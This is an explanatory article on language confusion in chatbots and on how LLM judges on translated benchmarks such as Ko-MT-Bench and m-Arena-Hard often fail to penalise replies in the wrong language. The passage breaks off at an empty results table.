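# Wrong-language replies and language confusion in multilingual chat benchmarks scored by AI judges

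## Translated chat benchmarks and replies in the wrong language

A user asks a chatbot in Korean how to remove limescale from a kettle, and the chatbot answers in English. The advice is sound and clear, and a second language model, which grades the answers, gives it 9 out of 10, the same score it would have given the advice in Korean. The answer raises the chatbot's average on a Korean benchmark, even though a Korean speaker who reads no English couldn't use it.

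The exchange is hypothetical, but models have behaved like this. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) gave 100 Korean prompts to Llama 2 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. None of its replies was in Korean on every line, while all the replies from Llama 3.1, a later model in the same family, were.

A wrong-language reply is wholly or mainly in a language other than the one the user expects. To test chatbots outside English, developers translate a benchmark (a fixed set of questions) and have a language model, called the judge, score the answers. Wrong-language replies are a problem for this method because, if the judge doesn't account for the language of a reply, a model that answers Korean questions in English gets marks that many Korean users would not give it.

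### How the benchmarks work

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 English questions, with ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, and two kinds of general knowledge. Every question has two turns. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge, originally GPT-4, rates the reply from 1 to 10.

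Scoring a single reply in this way is called pointwise judging. The MT-Bench column in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), a public ranking of chatbots, came from pointwise scores. In pairwise judging, which MT-Bench also supports, the judge sees two replies to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise judging requires many comparisons when there are many models, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Pointwise scores can miss small differences between two replies, and they may drift with a new judge.

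Pairwise judges also tend to favor whichever answer comes first. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then reversed the order, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. On more typical pairs, it agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the voters agreed with one another. But MT-Bench's questions are in English, so agreement on them doesn't show how a judge would treat an answer in the wrong language.

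Arena-Hard is a pairwise benchmark. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built it from 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts. GPT-4-Turbo then rated the remaining prompts on qualities such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge, and the team sampled 500 prompts, mostly technical problems, from the topics that scored well.

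For each prompt, the judge compares the model's reply with one from a fixed baseline model, GPT-4-0314, and chooses one of five verdicts, ranging from "significantly better" for one reply, through a tie, to "significantly better" for the other. It judges each pair twice, with the order of the replies reversed the second time, for a total of 1,000 verdicts per model. A statistical model converts these verdicts into a win rate against the baseline.

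Pairwise judging can make a language switch easier to notice than pointwise judging does. When a pointwise judge reads an English answer to a Korean question, only the question indicates that the answer should be in Korean. A pairwise judge may also see a Korean answer beside the English one. But if both models answer in English, even a strict judge has no reason to prefer either for its language, so the win rate won't reveal the error. A pairwise score therefore depends on the opponent's language as well as the model's own.

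Some software mixes the two methods. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, describe an open-source program that runs several of these benchmarks with interchangeable judges. Its default judge reads both replies and gives each a score from 0 to 10. The program then turns the gap into a probability that reply B is the better one:

P(B is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (score of B − score of A)))

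When two replies have equal scores, each has a 0.5 probability of winning. If replies A and B are equally good in content but the judge takes two points off B because it is in English, B's probability of winning drops to about 0.35.

### The translated versions

Neither benchmark originally covered other languages, so teams translated them, which is the usual practice. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) surveyed public multilingual benchmarks of text generation and found only four built directly in the languages tested. It also noted that chat benchmarks, which have no single right answer to check against, tend to rely on judges.

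The best-known translation of Arena-Hard is m-Arena-Hard. In *Aya Expanse*, a report on a family of multilingual models from Cohere, Dang, Singh and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to translate the 500 prompts into 22 languages. With English, the benchmark covers 23 languages, including Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi, Korean and Ukrainian. Instead of using a fixed baseline, the team had GPT-4o compare their own models directly with rivals such as Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They also tried the smaller GPT-4o-mini as judge, but left it out of the final figures because its results differed considerably from GPT-4o's and tended to favor Aya Expanse.

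That first release is version 0.1. Version 2.0 has 498 prompts in each of 23 languages, and Khairi, D’souza and colleagues (2025) used it in *When Life Gives You Samples* to measure win rates against proprietary models like Google's Gemini. Lushtaku and colleagues returned to a fixed baseline for each version, using Aya Expanse 8B for version 0.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for version 2.0. Two published m-Arena-Hard win rates may therefore come from different prompts and different opponents, so readers should check both before comparing the rates.

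MT-Bench has several translations. Weber, Thellmann and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning*, built MT-Bench-X by translating the questions into German, French, Italian and Spanish with DeepL and having fluent speakers correct the results. The German version needed 31 edits and the Italian 72, many because DeepL had made the pronouns in users' requests plural. Devine (2024), in *Tagengo*, tested a chat model on MT-Bench versions in six languages.

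The table sets out the original arrangements, most of them as Lushtaku and colleagues list them.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Languages | Original judge | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, two turns each | English | GPT-4 | Score from 1 to 10; pairwise mode also available |
| MT-Bench-X | 80 per language, two turns each | 5, including English | GPT-4 | Same two modes, with translated judge prompts |
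| Arena-Hard 0.1 | 500 | English | GPT-4-Turbo | Pairwise against GPT-4-0314 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 750 | English | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | Pairwise against o3-mini, or Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing |
| m-Arena-Hard 0.1 | 500 per language | 23, including English | GPT-4o | Pairwise, model against model |
| m-Arena-Hard 2.0 | 498 per language | 23, including English | GPT-4o | Pairwise win rates |

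Translation can also introduce errors into the prompts. The sample prompt on the *m-ArenaHard* dataset page asks, in Persian, how to add a toolbar "in a piece," which looks like a literal translation of "fragment," a term from Android programming. A model that answers that question badly may still have understood the Persian.

Kreutzer and colleagues measured how much such damage can change a score. They took 250 prompts per language that people had written in Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Turkish, translated them into another language and back, and had GPT-4o compare two models' replies to the original prompts and to the back-translated ones. The margin between Aya Expanse 8B and Gemma 2 9B shifted by 0.02 on average with Google Translate as the translator and by 0.14 with Aya Expanse 32B. Most of the shifts favored Aya Expanse 8B. The small shift with Google Translate is mildly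 reassuring for m-Arena-Hard, but a change in win rate on a translated benchmark can still have causes other than the language of the reply.

### The wording of the judge prompts

The public judge prompts for MT-Bench don't mention the language of the reply, either as a quality to judge or as something to disregard. The prompt for scoring a single reply lists six qualities: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The pairwise prompt lists the same six and tells the judge to choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question. It also tells the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. For math and reasoning questions, Zheng and colleagues wrote separate prompts that mention only correctness and helpfulness.

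Under Arena-Hard's longer prompt, the judge first writes its own answer, then uses it to find mistakes in the two replies. Next it considers whether they are helpful, relevant and concise, then their creativity and novelty where that applies, and finally whether they leave out anything important. This prompt also has no instruction about language. Li and colleagues offer a statistical correction for style features that might sway a judge, but it covers only the length of the answer and the density of headers, bold text and lists.

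In 2023 and 2024, an instruction about language in the judge prompt would have made little difference, because the questions and nearly all the answers were in English. The omission began to matter when others applied the method to new languages. Weber and colleagues translated the judge prompt along with the questions, so the German version lists the same six qualities. Some later teams rewrote the prompt to mention language.

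A judge may consider a reply's language even if the prompt doesn't mention language. The MT-Bench list of criteria begins with "such as," so it is open-ended. A judge could reasonably mark down an English answer as unhelpful to someone who wrote in Korean, or accept it because it is correct. Only tests of judges can show how they treat such answers. For m-Arena-Hard 0.1, Dang and colleagues took their judge prompt from a 2024 paper by Üstün and colleagues, so the wording of Arena-Hard's prompt is weak evidence of how GPT-4o scored those replies.

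### Three levels of language confusion

A wrong-language reply is the extreme form of what Marchisio and colleagues call "language confusion", a model's failure to keep to the language the user wants. They distinguish three levels of it.

- **Whole reply.** The user asks a question in Arabic and the entire answer is in English.
- **Line.** Some lines are in the right language and others are not, as when a recipe in Spanish ends with a paragraph of serving tips in English.
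- **Word.** A single foreign word or phrase turns up in an otherwise correct sentence. The paper demonstrates this on its own readers, complaining of "a jarring user 经验," with the Chinese word for "experience" where the English one belongs.

The harm to the reader depends on how much of the reply is in the wrong language. Someone who reads only Arabic can't understand a reply written entirely in another language, while most readers can get past one stray word. A judge might also treat these cases differently, and a finding about one may not apply to another.

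Language confusion is an error, unlike code-switching, the natural alternation between languages that is common among bilingual people. Japanese writers routinely use the English abbreviation "AI", in Latin letters, in Japanese sentences, but the English word "article" in place of the Japanese one would look like a malfunction. Both uses mix scripts, but a Japanese speaker would plausibly write only the first. People can usually judge this at a glance, but it is harder to detect with software.

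### Deciding which language to expect

Judging whether a reply is in the wrong language requires knowing which language was expected. If the user doesn't specify a language, the expected language is that of the prompt, a setting Marchisio and colleagues call monolingual generation. If the user asks for a different language, for instance by writing in English and adding "Respond in French," the expected language is the one requested, which they call cross-lingual generation.

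If the user wrote "Respond in French," an English reply breaks an explicit instruction, and both the MT-Bench pairwise prompt and the Arena-Hard prompt mention following instructions. If the user simply wrote in French, the judge has no explicit language instruction to cite. Most prompts in translated benchmarks are of this second kind, so these benchmarks test judges on cases where the judge prompts are least specific.

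The rule works for most chat questions, but some replies need more care.

A user who asks in Korean for an English version of a letter should get the letter in English and any comment on the translation in Korean. A Korean question about a long English document pasted into the prompt should get a Korean answer, because the question sets the expected language even though most of the words are English. MT-Bench contains material of this sort, and Weber and colleagues point out that the judge needs some ability to translate, for example from Chinese.

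**Code.** Programming languages take their keywords from English, and Korean programmers expect to see them in English. The explanation around the code should be in Korean, and on a strict reading the comments inside it should be too. When Weber and colleagues prepared training data, they marked code in which the comments needed translating but the control statements did not. DeepL nevertheless translated some variable names and, in MT-Bench-X, some control sequences. Since Arena-Hard is mostly technical, a proper Korean reply on m-Arena-Hard may contain a lot of English-looking text.

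One MT-Bench question is to find f(2) for the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14. The correct reply can be just "0", which isn't in any language. It makes sense to exempt such replies from a language check, since there is nothing for the user to misread. Very short replies in words are harder to check because language identification software is unreliable on them. Marchisio and colleagues applied it only to lines of more than four words and removed prompts that called for one-word answers, code or equations, so their counts don't cover many of the tasks in Arena-Hard.

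A Korean reply about American companies will probably contain some names in Latin letters, which is normal. Loanwords in the local script, such as 컴퓨터 for "computer," are Korean words. The doubtful cases are technical terms that some writers translate and others leave in English. Marchisio and colleagues chose to be lenient. They dropped capitalized words from the English dictionary they used to detect stray English words, and they removed questions about subjects such as American national parks and brands. A stricter rule would catch more real errors, but it would also mark down replies that a Korean reader would find ordinary.

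## Automatic counts of how often models use the wrong language

Language identification software, which names the language of a piece of text, can check thousands of replies cheaply without an AI judge. Most published rates of language confusion come from this software or from simpler checks of the script. These rates measure how often models use a language other than the expected one, and therefore how often a judge has a language error to notice or miss.

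### The Language Confusion Benchmark

The best-known test is the Language Confusion Benchmark, which Marchisio and colleagues released in 2024. It covers 15 languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. In 2,600 prompts, the user implies the expected language by writing in it. In another 4,500, the user writes in English and requests a reply in one of the other 14 languages.

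The prompts with an implied language are short, everyday questions, such as how to look after chopsticks (in Chinese) or how to calculate the Gini index (in German). Some come from existing multilingual datasets, and native speakers wrote new ones in French, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. For the half with a requested language, the team took English prompts from two public collections and added instructions like "Reply in Turkish." They also collected 99 harder prompts, with a median length of 159 words. To answer one of these, a model must list the statistical methods in a text, write five fill-in-the-blank questions and write a 100-word summary.

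Each model writes at most 100 tokens per prompt (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is about a paragraph of English. The limit keeps the test inexpensive to run, but a model passes if it would have switched from Korean to English only after the first 100 tokens. The limit also favors models that break text into smaller pieces, since they produce less text in 100 tokens and have fewer chances to use the wrong language.

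### The detector and its three pass rates

The software checks each reply in three steps.

1. It splits the reply into lines at the line breaks.
2. It runs fastText, a free language identification program, on every line of more than four words. If any of these lines is in the wrong language, the reply fails.
3. It searches the remaining replies for stray words. In Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian, it looks for words from an English dictionary. In languages that use the Latin alphabet, it looks for characters from outside that alphabet, such as a Chinese character in a Spanish sentence.

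No off-the-shelf tool reliably identified the language of single words, so the third step is a compromise and misses some wrong-language text. A three-word English heading in a Spanish reply passes both checks, because the line is too short for fastText and its letters are all Latin. A Chinese word in a Korean sentence can also pass, because the word check for Korean covers only English.

The results go into three formulas. R is the set of all replies, E_L is the set of replies with at least one wrong-language line, and E_W is the set of replies with a stray word. Vertical bars mean the number of replies in a set, and the backslash means "leaving out."

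Line-level pass rate: LPR = |R \ E_L| / |R|

Word-level pass rate: WPR = |(R \ E_L) \ E_W| / |R \ E_L|

Combined pass rate: LCPR = 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR)

WPR leaves out replies that failed on a line, because nearly all of them would fail on words too. This can make WPR very misleading on its own. Marchisio and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 100 Arabic prompts with one reply fully in Arabic and 99 in English. Its LPR is 1%, but its WPR is 100% because the single Arabic reply contains no English words. The combined rate is a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of two numbers, so here it is about 2%. If no reply passes the line check, WPR can't be calculated.

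### Results for the models of 2024

The table gives line-level pass rates, as percentages, for six of the twelve chat models in the original study. Newer models have since superseded all of them.

| Model | Implied language, average | Implied, Korean | Requested language, average | Requested, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0 | 0.0 | 30.3 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 | 100.0 | 81.4 | 51.5 |
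| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 64.0 | 58.2 | 41.1 |
| Command R | 98.6 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 69.2 |
| Command R+ Refresh | 99.3 | 100.0 | 95.4 | 95.9 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 100.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 |

When users wrote in the language they wanted a reply in, models either had a serious problem or almost none. Llama 3 70B failed on every Korean prompt and on 69% of the German ones, although German training data is plentiful. Llama 3.1, released a few months later, passed 99% of the time. Averages can also hide large differences between languages. Mistral Large passed on 99% of Italian prompts and 19% of Hindi ones.

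Explicit requests were harder for nearly every model. GPT-4o dropped from 98.9% to 92.4%, and Llama 3.1 still failed on almost half of the requests for Korean. These prompts are written entirely in English, so a model that tends to continue in the prompt's language may reply in English even though the prompt names another language. Translated chat benchmarks mostly consist of prompts with an implied language, so the first two columns are more relevant to them.

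Stray words were rarer among the replies that passed the line check. In the six languages with other scripts, GPT-4o had a WPR of 99.7% when the prompt implied the reply language and 98.1% when it requested one. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, was the exception, at 73.7% and 68.2%.

### What makes confusion more likely

Language confusion is partly due to chance. A model usually picks each token at random from a shortlist of likely candidates, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks the less likely ones. With an implied language, Command R's WPR was 97.2% at temperature 0, where the model always takes the likeliest token, and 86.5% at temperature 1. In Japanese and Chinese it fell to about 75%. The main results used a temperature of 0.3, so they may overstate how well a model does at higher temperatures.

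In 15 of Command R's Chinese replies, Marchisio and colleagues found nine "confusion points," where the model switched to English. The shortlist averaged 3.6 candidates at these points and 1.6 elsewhere, which suggests that switches happen when the model is uncertain about how to continue, though nine cases are very few. Lowering the temperature doesn't always help. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the wrong-language token was the most likely one at 57% of confusion points in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Always taking the most likely token reduced the share of its translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%.

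More complex prompts also cause more confusion, at least when the prompt requests a language. GPT-4o passed on more than 97% of the simpler prompts and 82.1% of the complex ones, while Llama 3.1 70B passed on 67.7% of the complex ones. The complex prompts are also much longer, but Marchisio and colleagues found no clear pattern when they sorted prompts by length, and they attributed the difference to complexity. The position of the language instruction mattered too. Command R passed about 85% of the time when the instruction stood alone at the start or end of the prompt, and 69% when it was part of a sentence like "Write an essay in Korean."

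Instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests rather than continue a text, had the largest effect. In six Asian and Middle Eastern languages, the untuned Llama 3 70B had an LPR of 94.7%, while the tuned version had 12.1%. Command R's LPR instead rose with tuning, from 85.9% to 99.6%. To test whether the language of the tuning data was responsible, the team tuned the base version of Command R themselves. English-only data lowered its LPR over all 15 languages from 86.2% to 77.8%, while data that was 90% English and 10% multilingual raised it to 98.3%. So a model can be good at Korean and still answer in English because its instruction tuning was in English.

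### A graded measure

Under LPR, a Korean reply with one English line fails just like a reply entirely in English. A simple remedy is to also report the share of all lines that are in the right language. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) reports both figures for Llama 3 8B with implied languages. The model's LPR was 36.5%, and 39.9% of its lines were in the right language. If the failed replies had half their lines in the right language, the second figure would have been far higher, so most of them must have been almost entirely in the wrong language.

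Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, proposed a more elaborate measure called language confusion entropy. Their software identifies the language of every line, or every word, and works out what proportion p(x) of the text is in each language x. The formula treats expected languages (the set X₁) and unexpected ones (X₂) differently:

H = − Σ over X₁ of (1 − p(x)) log p(x) − Σ over X₂ of p(x) log p(x)

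Text entirely in the expected language scores 0. If Arabic is expected and the text is 90% Arabic and 10% English, the score is about 0.24, using natural logarithms. An even split scores 0.69, and text that is 10% Arabic and 90% English scores 2.17. The score also depends on the number of unexpected languages. Splitting the 10% evenly between English and French raises the score from 0.24 to 0.31.

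On the Language Confusion Benchmark, the line-level version correlated with LPR at −0.83, so the two rank models similarly. The word-level version correlated less strongly with WPR, at −0.5, partly because Chen and colleagues checked for words from any language, while WPR mainly detects English words.

The measure has two drawbacks for chat benchmarks. If a reply contains no Arabic, the formula takes the logarithm of zero and has no finite value, so it doesn't suit a single wrong-language reply. When an English prompt requests French, Chen and colleagues include both languages in the expected set, even though an English reply would ignore the request. Pass rates are cruder but easier to interpret, and nearly all later studies report some version of them.

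### Rates for models of 2025 and 2026

Cohere, which made both the benchmark and the Command models, published new results in *Command A* (2025). When prompts requested a reply in a specific language, its Command R+ Refresh still had the highest LPR, at 95.5%. Command A and Qwen 2.5 72B each scored 93.0%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 91.8%, Llama 3.3 70B 91.3%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 90.6% each. GPT-4o scored 88.9%, 3.5 points lower than in the original study. That difference may reflect a different version or settings, and gaps of that size between two reports don't mean much.

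Indonesian was among the weakest languages for most of these models; Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed only 78.9% of the time. Some of these failures may be detector errors, because Indonesian is very close to Malay and a program that confuses the two will fail correct replies. Llama 3.3's 78.9% in Korean is harder to explain that way, because no other major language uses the Korean script.

Zhang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, chose not to use the benchmark because they observed that some of its prompts call for replies that naturally mix languages and that its detector sometimes makes mistakes. Instead, they had models translate English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They used only sentences whose reference translation contains no Latin letters, so any Latin letter in the output counts as an error. They counted Chinese and Japanese characters separately.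 The table shows the percentage of translations with at least one such character.

| Model | Latin letters | Chinese or Japanese characters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 | 1.21 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.07 | 2.27 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.1 | 4.5 |

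Among the large proprietary models of 2025, even stray letters were rare on this task. The smaller Llama and Qwen models did much worse, though the results for Gemma and the large Qwen model show that size doesn't fully explain the gap. Translation is also an easy case because the request centers on the output language, so these figures are weak evidence of how often models would use the wrong language in a long answer to a technical question.

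How a study treats English can affect its measured rate of language confusion more than which model it tests. A low rate may only mean that the study ignored English. In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, first ignoring any English in the replies and then counting it as an error. On the Language Confusion Benchmark's implied-language prompts, 96.1% of replies passed under the first rule and 83.5% under the second. On prompts that requested a language, the figures were 93.7% and 43.9%. Even the second rule exempted capitalized words, units, function names and web addresses.

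*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) ran the benchmark on small models (up to 4 billion parameters), with four sample exchanges in each prompt. Confusion was worse when the expected language had a non-Latin script, but it was not strongly linked to how much text in that language is available online.

*KiranaBench* (2026) tests newer models by having them run a simulated neighborhood shop and order stock by e-mail from suppliers who each read only one language. An e-mail in the wrong language buys nothing, which hurts the model's score. Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 never failed with the English supplier, but Qwen3.8 failed in 19% of its e-mails to the supplier who reads Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, and Gemma 4 failed in 42% of its e-mails to the Hindi supplier. Across all e-mails, their failure rates were only 5% and 7%, so an average dominated by English can obscure frequent failures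 in Hindi.

Most of the 2026 figures are for open models, so much less is known about the leading proprietary models of late 2026. Given the 2025 results, their wrong-language rates are probably low on simple questions in major languages.

The simplest way to reduce wrong-language replies is to name the language in the prompt. In *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026) found that this cut Llama 3 8B's wrong-language summaries from 98% to 6% in Arabic, though only from nearly 100% to 27% in Korean. Other teams block or discourage wrong-language tokens as the model writes, or retrain it on the exact points where it switches. Choo and colleagues' retraining method raised the average pass rate from 96.7% to 99.2% across five tests that ignored English, with almost no loss of accuracy on other tasks.

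### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and the working can be in a different language from the answer. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, reasons almost entirely in English but mostly answers in the language of the question. This isn't a problem for users who read only the answer, unless the English carries over into it.

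Models are more likely to answer in the wrong language when the mathematics is harder. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (Shafique and Marchisio, 2026) tested five reasoning models and three ordinary chat models on problems in eight languages, at four levels from school mathematics to the hardest Olympiad questions. Every prompt told the model which language to reason and answer in. On Bengali problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered in Bengali 98.1% of the time at the easiest level and 0.5% of the time at the next. Between the same two levels, OLMo-3-7B-Think's rate of answering Chinese problems in Chinese fell from 77.6% to 13.9%.

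DeepSeek's accuracy rose as it switched languages. In Bengali it rose from 47.5% to 50.9%, even though the problems had become harder. In Swahili it rose from 4.5% to 35.7% as the share of answers in Swahili fell from 85.3% to 1.6%. This is probably because the model is better at mathematics in its dominant language. A score based only on correctness rewards the switch, which is the concern with a judge that ignores language.

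Some of the drop could be a measurement problem. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) found a milder version of the pattern in Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B, and mentions that answers to harder problems also contain more formulas, which leave less ordinary text to identify. But formulas can't be the main cause of the collapses, because Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking was tested on the same problems with the same detector and still gave at least 90% of its answers in the right language at the hardest level, in all eight languages. None of its reasoning on the Arabic problems was in Arabic, so reasoning in English doesn't force a model to answer in English.

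Very short answers can also be in the wrong language. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026) describes Qwen3 models that reasoned in English about a German puzzle and then answered "green" instead of "grün," which the automatic grader marked wrong. The Language Confusion Benchmark has no prompts of this kind.

### Why these rates don't transfer directly to chat benchmarks

The Language Confusion Benchmark leaves out prompts that ask for lists, as well as coding and math prompts, which make up a quarter of MT-Bench and much of Arena-Hard. Choo and colleagues' results suggest that the task can matter a lot. When they counted English as an error, 83.5% of four models' replies to the benchmark's implied-language prompts passed, and 99.65% of the words were in the right language, so the failures must have been mostly stray words in otherwise correct replies. On MMMLU, a set of exam questions translated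 into many languages, the same four models had only 58% of their words in the right language. A few technical terms can't account for that much English, so the models often wrote whole passages of their answers in English. A model with a good LPR on everyday questions may still produce many wrong-language replies on harder ones.

The original study can't settle the question for m-Arena-Hard either. Its complex prompts are the most similar to Arena-Hard's, but they all explicitly request a language, while m-Arena-Hard's usually only imply it. The study also has no prompts in eight of m-Arena-Hard's 23 languages, including Greek, Hebrew, Persian and Ukrainian. All its prompts are single-turn, so it can't show whether a model switches to English in the second turn of MT-Bench.

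Running the same detector on replies from a chat benchmark would create new errors, since it could mark a correct Korean answer as the wrong language because the answer contains code. Checking the script instead of the language avoids some mistakes. Choo and colleagues examined 10,937 cases that their script-based software had flagged and found only nine false alarms. But a script check can't distinguish languages that share an alphabet. When Ukarapol and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B for French summaries without naming the language, fastText classified 40.6% of them as being in another language, while a script check flagged 0.24% of the tokens.

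A team that wants to know how many of its m-Arena-Hard replies are in the wrong language therefore has to count them itself, after removing code. It should also read a sample of the flagged replies.

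## Reports from teams that ran multilingual benchmarks

Some teams that ran translated chat benchmarks read the replies, and a few noticed that the judge had given good marks to answers in the wrong language. They usually mention this in a sentence or two of a long paper about something else. These remarks come from real scoring runs, so they show that judges overlook language in practice. They don't show how often, because the teams rarely counted the judge's errors. Only one team included the comparison needed to show what a language penalty changes.

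The reports probably also overrepresent cases where the judge failed. Most people would expect a judge to mark down an English answer to a Korean question, so few teams would write about one that did.

### The Korean MT-Bench

The best-known remark is in the *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (April 2024), in which the South Korean company NAVER Cloud introduced two models built for Korean and English, HCX-L and the smaller HCX-S. To test them as chatbots, the team created Ko-MT-Bench by translating MT-Bench into Korean and editing the result to sound natural. For example, the request to start every sentence with the letter A became a request to start with the syllable 하.

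They also changed the judge prompt, instructing the judge to deduct points on the Korean questions if a reply was in a different language from the question, unless the user had asked for a translation.

The table shows some of the results. The team multiplied the usual MT-Bench scores by ten, so they are out of 100. KoIF is NAVER Cloud's own test of whether a model follows instructions, with 600 items from 32 Korean language tasks.

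| Model | MT-Bench (English) | Ko-MT-Bench | KoIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 70B | 71.8 | 58.3 | 6.5 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 78.5 | 48.7 | 18.4 |
| KORani 13B | 42.5 | 36.9 | 20.5 |
| EEVE 10.8B | 73.1 | 66.7 | 40.2 |
| HCX-S | 71.6 | 65.1 | 46.9 |
| HCX-L | 80.3 | 76.3 | 54.3 |

About 98% of LLaMA 2 70B's replies to the Korean questions were in English. This is consistent with what Marchisio and colleagues found when they gave Korean prompts to a Llama 2 model of the same size. NAVER Cloud remarks that the judge tended to score replies regardless of whether they were in the same language as the question. The model's score supports this, since the remaining 2% of its replies can have contributed at most 2 of its 58.3 points.

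LLaMA 2 70B scored 6.7 points below SOLAR in English but 9.6 points above it in Korean. In Korean it also beat KORani, a model trained specifically for Korean, by more than 20 points. Someone using the Ko-MT-Bench scores to choose a chatbot for Korean users would therefore rank LLaMA 2 70B above KORani, even though LLaMA 2 70B hardly ever answered in Korean.

On KoIF, the order is reversed, and LLaMA 2 70B comes last of the six. NAVER Cloud scored a similar English test by how closely each reply overlapped with a reference answer. If it scored KoIF the same way, replies in English would have matched almost nothing. But the tasks also differ, so the reversal doesn't prove that the judge was lenient.

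NAVER Cloud doesn't say whether the team added the instruction to deduct points after noticing the judge's behavior, or saw that behavior in the final run despite the instruction. The remark comes directly after the final results, which slightly favors the second reading.

The judge can't have deducted much for LLaMA 2 70B's English replies to the Korean questions. If those replies were as good as the model's answers to the English questions, the judge took off an average of 13.5 points out of 100, or 1.35 on the usual ten-point scale. If they were worse, perhaps because the model misunderstood some of the Korean, the deduction was smaller. SOLAR scored 29.8 points lower in Korean than in English, but NAVER Cloud doesn't report what share of its replies were in English, so the drop could have come from poor Korean, deductions or both.

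### Judges that ignored an explicit instruction

Two other teams described the order of events more clearly. Both told the judge to consider language and later saw it give full credit to English replies.

The earlier report, *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2023), compared ways of training small models to follow instructions in several languages. Native speakers translated 50 prompts into each test language, and GPT-3.5 scored every reply from 1 to 3. The judge prompt was close to MT-Bench's, with an added sentence requiring the reply to be in the same language as the instruction.

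In one failure the team printed, a user asks in Chinese for help planning a wedding, and the model replies in English that it would be happy to help and asks for more details. GPT-3.5, the judge, gave this reply 3 out of 3. In its explanation, it described the reply as polite and friendly and noted that the reply asked for relevant information, but didn't mention the language. The judge had evidently understood the Chinese question, so poor comprehension doesn't explain the score.

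Chen and colleagues therefore ran fastText on every reply, changed the score to 0 if the language was wrong, and compared each model's total before and after this step. Unlike most of these reports, their paper shows the effect of a penalty on the same replies. Models tuned only on English data lost far more than the others. After the check, they generally kept reasonable scores in Spanish and French but scored very low in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese.

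The comparison appears only in a chart of averages over six languages. One of these is English, where an English-tuned model is unlikely to switch languages, so the average understates the loss in the other five. The chart also doesn't show how many wrong-language replies GPT-3.5 had already marked down, because replies it had scored 1 and replies it had scored 3 both end up at 0.

The same paper reports that GPT-3.5's scores agreed closely with those of human raters, who had instructions to give 0 for an incorrect language. The correlations were between 0.87 and 0.97 in four languages. However, the comparison covered 12 models that had all been tuned on multilingual data or on the language of the test, and it left out the English-only models, which switched languages most. The correlations are therefore weak evidence about how GPT-3.5 scores replies in the wrong language, and they don't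 necessarily contradict the wedding example.

Masala, Ilie-Ablachim and colleagues (2024), in *Vorbești Românește?*, had the same trouble with a stronger judge, GPT-4o. They were building models for Romanian and translated MT-Bench by hand to test them. Most answers from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models they started from were "somewhat correct", but were either entirely in English or began with a few Romanian words before reverting to English. The team asked GPT-4o to penalize answers that weren't in Romanian, but found that it "scarcely does this" and gave English answers the same score with or without the request.

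This is the strongest of the reports because the team compared the judge's behavior with and without the instruction. But they don't say how many replies they compared or print the instruction's wording alongside their finding. The wording matters because a vague instruction might have failed where a precise one would have worked.

They then used language identification software to give every non-Romanian answer a 0, with a few manual rules for prompts where the software made mistakes. They report how many replies this affected. Each model answered 160 questions, counting both turns.

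| Model | Answers in Romanian | Average score, others set to 0 | Answers in Romanian when asked for it | Average score when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
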